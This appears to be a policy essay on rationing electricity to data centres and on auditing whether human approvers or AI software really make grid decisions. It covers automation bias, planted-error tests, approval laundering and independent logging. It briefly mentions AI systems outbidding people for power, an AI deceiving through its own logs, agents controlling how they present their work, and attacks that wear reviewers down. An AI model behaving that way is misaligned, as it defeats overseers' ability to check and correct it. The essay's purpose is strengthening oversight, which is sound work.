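When there is not enough electricity for everyone, officials can rank the users or let prices decide. Suppose a region normally uses 10,000 megawatts, including 1,000 for one data centre, and has to cut 800. If everyone loses the same share, the data centre gives up 80 megawatts and everyone else gives up 720. Under a rule that puts homes and hospitals first, the data centre gives up all 800 and keeps 200 for its most important work.

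Supporters of priority rules argue that heating and medical care should not depend on who can pay most. On the figures above, a data centre that earns $2 per chip-hour would keep running until electricity cost about $1,300 per megawatt-hour, a price many households could not afford for long. Most households also pay a fixed rate and cannot bid for power hour by hour, so the market price would not reflect how badly they need it.

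Defenders of prices reply that officials know too little to rank users well. A rule that puts hospitals ahead of computing would protect the hospital building but might cut off the data centre that analyses its scans. The data centre's customers know which of their jobs can wait, and a price gives them a reason to say so honestly. Defenders of prices also object that a priority list would reflect the choices of a few officials and whoever lobbied them, rather than those of the millions of people whose decisions shape prices.

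One proposal would allocate electricity without making households bid against large users. SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, would offer a service that cuts off a large user's electricity whenever the local price rises above $25 per megawatt-hour. The service would be voluntary and available only where the grid needs no upgrades. A company whose work can wait would get a connection without anyone having to judge whether that work is worthwhile.

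The claim that prices reflect human choices weakens as software does more of the buying. If one AI agent rents chips and another program bids for the electricity to run them, people have chosen only the budgets, and perhaps only in broad terms. In Kulveit and colleagues' severe scenario, AI systems outbid people for electricity. This could happen without anyone breaking market rules if the AI systems had more money to spend than households.

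A legislature can use both methods by guaranteeing a basic supply to homes and essential services and letting prices divide the rest. It should define essential services by what they do, so that processing the hospital's scans counts wherever it is done. It should also require proof, because otherwise any data centre could falsely claim to do essential work. If the data centre in the example proved that its essential work needs 50 megawatts, it would keep that supply even in the worst shortage. Its other customers would have to pay the market price for their electricity or wait.

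## Verifying who made an infrastructure decision

An official who approves a grid connection, or an operator who approves a plan to cut a data centre's power, normally signs the approval. The signature proves the signer's formal authority, but not that the signer's judgement determined the result. The record looks the same whether the signer studied the case for a week or approved it with little thought.

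An auditor can help establish whether the approver or the software made a decision by asking what would have happened if the software's recommendation had been bad. If the approver would probably have stopped it, she was making the decision, even when she agreed with the software. The software was making the decision if a bad recommendation would have been approved as easily as a good one.

### Tracing one approval

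Suppose a data centre that draws 100 megawatts asks its utility for another 200. The utility's planning director approves the expansion, but AI software has influenced the decision at five points.

| Stage | What the software did | What the director did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Predicted 250 megawatts of spare local capacity in 2029 | A forecast with a hotter summer, which leaves 120 |
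| Options | Produced 40 designs and displayed three | A design that adds 100 megawatts now and the rest after a new line |
| Ranking | Put the full expansion first, giving speed half the score | The ranking with more weight on reliability |
| Draft | Wrote a 60-page case for approval | That the most serious objection was on page 52 |
| Deadline | Scheduled 12 approvals for the same day | That this one could have waited a month |

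The director probably didn't read all 60 pages. Twelve approvals in an eight-hour day leave 40 minutes for each, and 60 pages of 400 words take about 100 minutes at normal reading speed. Even if she had read them, she would still have been choosing from a list that software had cut from 40 designs to three.

The use of AI at every stage doesn't prove that AI made the decision. The person responsible for the decision might have set the ranking weights herself, or asked for the two-stage design and rejected it for a good reason. An investigator can find out which stages mattered by changing one at a time. The expansion fits if the forecast shows 250 megawatts of spare capacity but not if it shows 120, so the decision depended on the forecast, and the investigator should ask who checked it. If the full expansion still ranks first with different weights, the investigator doesn't need to examine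 the weights further.

### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Someone with her credentials approved at a certain time | Whether she understood what she approved |
| Record of what she saw | Which facts and alternatives were on her screen | Whether she read them |
| Time spent | That she can't have read the file, if the time is very short | What she did with the time, if it is long |
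| Override rate | How often people reject recommendations | Whether they reject the right ones |
| Interview | Whether she can explain the choice | Whether she had those reasons before she signed |
| Independent re-analysis | Whether another team, starting from the raw data, reaches the same result | Who determined the original result |

A signed log may not prove what the approver agreed to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system carries out. To prevent this, the approver could sign a digital fingerprint of the exact command, and the equipment could refuse any command with a different fingerprint. This doesn't help if the approver can't tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that agents' approval prompts show commands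 instead of their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside the script.

Records of what the approver saw are most useful for proving that she did not make the decision. A saved copy of the night manager's "30 MW plan ready" screen would prove that she didn't choose which jobs to cut, because the screen didn't list them. A copy of a screen full of relevant facts would be much weaker evidence that she did choose. A change to the proposed plan is better evidence of a human decision than a plain approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's service for building agents offers both simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person alter the proposed action first. If an operator moves the hospital's job to the bottom of the list of cuts, that change is evidence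 that she used her own judgement.

The best recent evidence on time and confidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were each given six tasks to do with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent.

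Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Time is therefore a useful signal of careful review, though some of the extra minutes may have gone into repairing the defect after finding it. It would become less useful once employees knew an auditor was timing them, since they could leave a window open without reading it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the careful reviews from the others.

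Participants' confidence was nearly worthless as evidence. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An interviewer should therefore ask an approver what would have made her refuse, or whether she checked this case more thoroughly than usual, rather than whether she was sure. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their own thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught.

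### The trouble with override rates

Companies can easily count how often their staff reject an AI recommendation, and a low figure may look like proof of a good system. Suppose the system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The operator catches a fraction *d* of the errors and wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of the sound recommendations. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different control rooms can produce the same result. Each of these three has an override rate of 1 per cent.

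| In 10,000 recommendations | Good system, careful operator | Poor system, rubber stamp | Poor system, random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors that the operator stops | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations that she rejects | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 900 | 990 |

A higher override rate wouldn't settle the matter either, because the operator could be rejecting sound recommendations. The auditor needs to know *d*, the share of errors the operator catches. Normal records don't contain it because nobody has listed the errors the operator missed.

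### Planting known errors

An auditor can measure *d* by planting recommendations that are known to be wrong among the ordinary ones. Suppose an operator receives 40 planted errors and catches 12. Her detection rate is 30 per cent. With only 40 tests, luck has a large effect, and the usual way to express this is a 95 per cent interval. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

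Here *p* is the detection rate (0.3), *n* is the number of tests (40) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 18 to 45 per cent. Even at the upper end, more than half of the errors would get through, so 40 tests are enough to show that this approval is a weak safeguard. With 400 tests and 120 errors caught, the interval would narrow to between 26 and 35 per cent.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors went unnoticed. If the operator stopped 100 real errors last year and catches 30 per cent of them, the system made about 333 errors, and about 233 got through. The ends of the interval give a range of 120 to 450 missed errors. The estimate is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

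A test in a control room could go as follows.

1. A team that doesn't report to the control room's managers collects real past recommendations and puts an error into some of them. Experienced operators with unlimited time confirm that someone with the information on the screen could find each error.
2. The operator works on a training simulator with the usual screens, alarms and shift length. The simulator has no connection to real equipment.
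3. The team plants errors rarely. People miss rare things more often than common ones, so a test in which every fourth recommendation is wrong would make the operator look better than she is. At 3 per cent, 40 errors require about 1,330 recommendations, or nine twelve-hour shifts of five-minute dispatch.
4. The team counts a catch only if she identifies the problem. It also counts how many sound recommendations she rejects, because an operator who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.
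5. Some errors are omissions, such as a missing alternative or a hidden alarm. The planning director might find every mistake in the three designs in front of her and never ask about the other 37.

The simulator matters because a planted switching command on the real grid could black out a district if the device meant to intercept it failed. Slow decisions allow a more realistic test. The planning director could receive a fictitious application among her real ones, and a colleague who knows it is fictitious could withdraw it after she signs but before anyone orders equipment.

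### What people do when they know it is a test

Airports have planted errors in security screening for decades. Their X-ray machines project images of bombs, guns and knives onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. Officers who spotted more planted images also found more of the real objects that undercover testers carried through, so the method measures real detection skill.

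However, the officers did better on the planted images than in the undercover tests, where they found 79 per cent of the objects. They knew about the monitoring, and some planted images look artificial. A regulator should therefore treat a score from a declared test as an upper estimate. Buser and colleagues also calculated that ranking officers takes an average of 125 images per officer for a rough comparison and 481 for a highly reliable one. An employer who dismissed an operator over a difference of two or three catches in 40 tests would be acting largely on chance.

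Secret tests reduce this distortion, but they take work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston sends its own analysts invented cases. A separate quality division, which reports directly to senior management, prepares the evidence, copies the police's packaging and paperwork, and knows the right answer. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 samples. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. The paper also cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false matches and missed more true ones on secret samples than on declared ones. Testers also have to keep inventing new material. *Covert Testing*, an archived page on American airport security, describes how testers switch to harder tests once officers start finding the old ones consistently.

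Tests also change behaviour for a while afterwards. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups were small, but Dissanayake and colleagues still found a significant difference after adjusting for task difficulty. If alertness fades that quickly, an operator who has just learned that she caught a planted error will do unusually well on the next few recommendations. Auditors who want to measure her normal performance should wait until the end of the series to tell her. Managers who mainly want to keep her alert could plant errors regularly and tell her about each one straight away, as airports do.

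### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice from software, or to miss a problem because the software didn't mention it. Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 30 per cent of the rest were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct assessments fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

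Language models can have a similar effect on people who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025.

The 44 physicians in this trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated three weeks before the trial began, which makes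 it less likely that the researchers chose the analysis to suit the result.

People can make worse decisions with bad AI advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below the level without AI.

Other experiments found much weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in its purest form in only about 7 per cent of cases among pathologists. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but may have made it more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and finds that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task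 Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine tested paid online workers with no stake in the result.

Grid operators may resist bad advice better than online workers do, because they are experts doing their own job. But an operator who sees the software's answer first has no opinion of her own to defend, unlike the pathologists, who had already formed one and were reluctant to give it up. The radiologists were experts too, and they did badly after only ten correct suggestions, whereas dispatch software may be right thousands of times in a row. Results differ so much between settings that a regulator has to measure the detection rate in a control room rather than use one from medicine.

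### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. Green argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well. In practice, people often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often override recommendations that were correct. Overrides are therefore not proof of good oversight.

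Green thinks such a rule can be worse than none. The supposed human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency and the supplier to the front-line employee. For example, if the night manager cuts off a hospital by pressing the button, the log will record her name.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review both. So a utility that wanted AI to rank data centre applications would have to show how well its planners catch planted errors before a regulator accepted "a person approves every case" as a safeguard.

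Green writes about government decisions in general, and the argument applies less to some infrastructure work. An overload on a power line shows up within minutes, so a dispatcher learns quickly from a bad choice. But the planning director may not find out whether the forecast was right until the summer of 2029, so Green's argument applies fully to her.

### Whether better working conditions help

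People may oversee software badly because they have poor screens, poor training and too much work. Employers can improve all three, but the evidence supports some of these remedies more than others.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the screen on which people review an AI agent's work. With the original screen, people working with the agent got a calculation about aquarium tickets wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The new screen showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Faster review is useful, but a company could easily use the time saved to give each employee more approvals to handle.

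Explanations are similarly unreliable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance and other research in which they reduced it by making the AI's answer easy to check. An explanation of the 2029 forecast should therefore include something the director can verify herself, such as how well the model predicted the last three summers.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial of AI-trained physicians, tested warnings by showing some of its 72 participants the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9), a real gain but possibly a small one. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the physicians were partly trusting more AI.

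*Deciding first.* Trusting the Tool also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation.

 

This suits slow decisions, since the planning director could write down her own limit for the site before opening the file. It is impractical for 288 dispatch results a day.

One option is to give each reviewer less work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which airport officers with a high workload found fewer planted items after ten minutes. The decline began at 2 per cent and then accelerated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Reviewers will likewise approve more requests if approval takes one click and refusal requires a two-page form.

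The reply is partly right, and employers should make these changes. But people did not come close to catching every error in any of the trials, and the new review screen made them feel more careful without making them so. An employer should repeat the planted-error test after each change and keep the changes that raise the detection rate.

### Many small approvals

Some decisions build up through smaller ones, so no one makes them at any particular moment. Suppose an agent prepares the data centre expansion and may spend up to $500,000 at a time. Over six months it makes 60 payments, including for a soil survey, a land option and deposits on transformers. The payments average $400,000, and each is within the agent's limit. By the time the file reaches the director, the company has spent $24 million and would have to write most of it off if the director refused.

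*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes the general problem that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Nothing about the 40th deposit looks wrong by itself. A limit on the total would help. If the agent had to stop and request approval at $2 million for any one site, a person would see the project after five payments, when dropping it was still cheap. The request should list what the agent has already done and what it plans to do next.

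Asking a person to approve all 60 payments separately would be a poor substitute. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of trouble, and in 80 of them the users had let the agent act without asking. An attacker can exploit this habit. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions Google DeepMind research on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

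However, fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less control. In measurements by Anthropic, cited in the same document, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. An auditor who finds few approvals in the log should look for interruptions before concluding that nobody was in charge.

### Approvers with their own AI tools

The director may ask another AI system to summarise the 60 pages and look for mistakes. This can help a great deal if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. If the ranking software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the director's assistant misses 20 per cent of those errors, 1 per cent of all cases will contain an undetected error. If both run on the same model and read the same faulty forecast, the assistant might miss 90 per cent of the errors, which would leave 4.5 per cent of all cases with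 an undetected error.

AI reviewers may defer to other tools much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models checking software for security flaws rely too heavily on reassuring results from a conventional scanning program. An auditor should therefore test the director with and without her assistant, and include some errors that the assistant is known to miss. If she catches 80 per cent of errors with the assistant but only 10 per cent of those it misses, the assistant is doing most of the checking.

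The director also needs some information that doesn't pass through either system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if she can see what is happening independently of the agents, whereas current agents choose how to present their work. She could have direct access to the meter readings behind the forecast, or a telephone number for the engineer who knows the substation.

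### Companies that guard their records

A company may refuse to show how its staff reach decisions, on the grounds that this would reveal trade secrets. Courts have already dealt with such a case involving Uber. The company had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and the drivers asked for the data behind these decisions. Uber said a team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand.

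In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its human reviews to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the review team had spoken to a driver before making a final decision. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, which gave the drivers additional rights under European data protection law. The lower court had accepted the human reviews, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

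The ruling is useful for infrastructure because the court looked at what the reviewers did and left it to the company to prove that their work mattered. But the ruling rests on individuals' rights over decisions that significantly affect them, so a town that objects to a data centre expansion could not simply rely on it. Legislators could write the same presumption into energy law by treating an approval as automated unless the utility can show what its staff contributed.

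Enforcement would need larger penalties than Uber faced. Six months after the ruling, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). A company with a billion-euro expansion at stake could choose to pay €4,000 a day to keep its decision-making secret.

### Logs that the system keeps about itself

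If an AI system writes the log of its own actions, a fault or a deliberate deception can affect both the actions and the log. Engineers can make old entries hard to alter unnoticed by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before. Changing one entry then changes every later fingerprint, and a regulator who receives the latest fingerprint each evening would notice. The method can't detect an entry that was false from the start or an action that the system never recorded.

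Separate equipment can provide a second record. The operator's terminal can save what she saw and pressed, and the breakers can count their own movements. An auditor can then compare these records with the command log. If the breakers moved 310 times in a month and the log contains 288 commands, 22 movements need an explanation. Some will be automatic relay actions or maintenance. The recorder should run on its own hardware and use an account that can add entries but not delete them. Neither the AI nor the control room's managers should have the password.

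### Audits, whistleblowers, separate logs and liability

| Measure | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Outsiders can demand records and plant errors | The company restricts what they may see |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report orders and habits that no log contains | Staff may not realise that their review is ineffective |
| Separate logging | The company and its AI can't quietly rewrite the record | It records what people did, not what they understood |
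| Liability for a named person | Someone has a personal reason to fix the problem | The company names a junior employee |

Separate logging should come first, because auditors and courts need evidence they can trust. It is also the easiest of these measures to specify in a contract. Its main drawback is that it creates a detailed record of employees' work, which an employer could use to discipline them for slowness, so access should be limited to auditors and investigators.

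Of the four, only audit rights directly measure whether approvals work, and only if auditors can plant errors. Auditors should also be able to choose which period and staff to audit. OpenAI restricted the outside investigators of its July breach to a single week of events, and a utility could similarly restrict auditors to a quiet week in spring.

Whistleblowers can report what logs don't record, such as a manager telling staff to approve everything before the shift ends. They most need protection from dismissal in small control rooms, where a manager can easily guess who complained. But whistleblowing depends on employees noticing the problem, and most of the programmers who missed a silent defect were confident that nothing was wrong.

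Liability needs the most care, for the reason Green gives. If the law punishes whoever signed, companies will have the night manager sign, and she may protect herself by rejecting sound plans or collecting paperwork. The liable person should be an executive who chooses the software and decides how many approvals each employee handles. The law could require that executive to commission annual planted-error tests and act on the results. An executive who learned that the control room caught 12 of 40 planted errors and changed nothing would then be liable for the next error that got through, while the operator who missed it would be liable only if she had ignored a clear warning.
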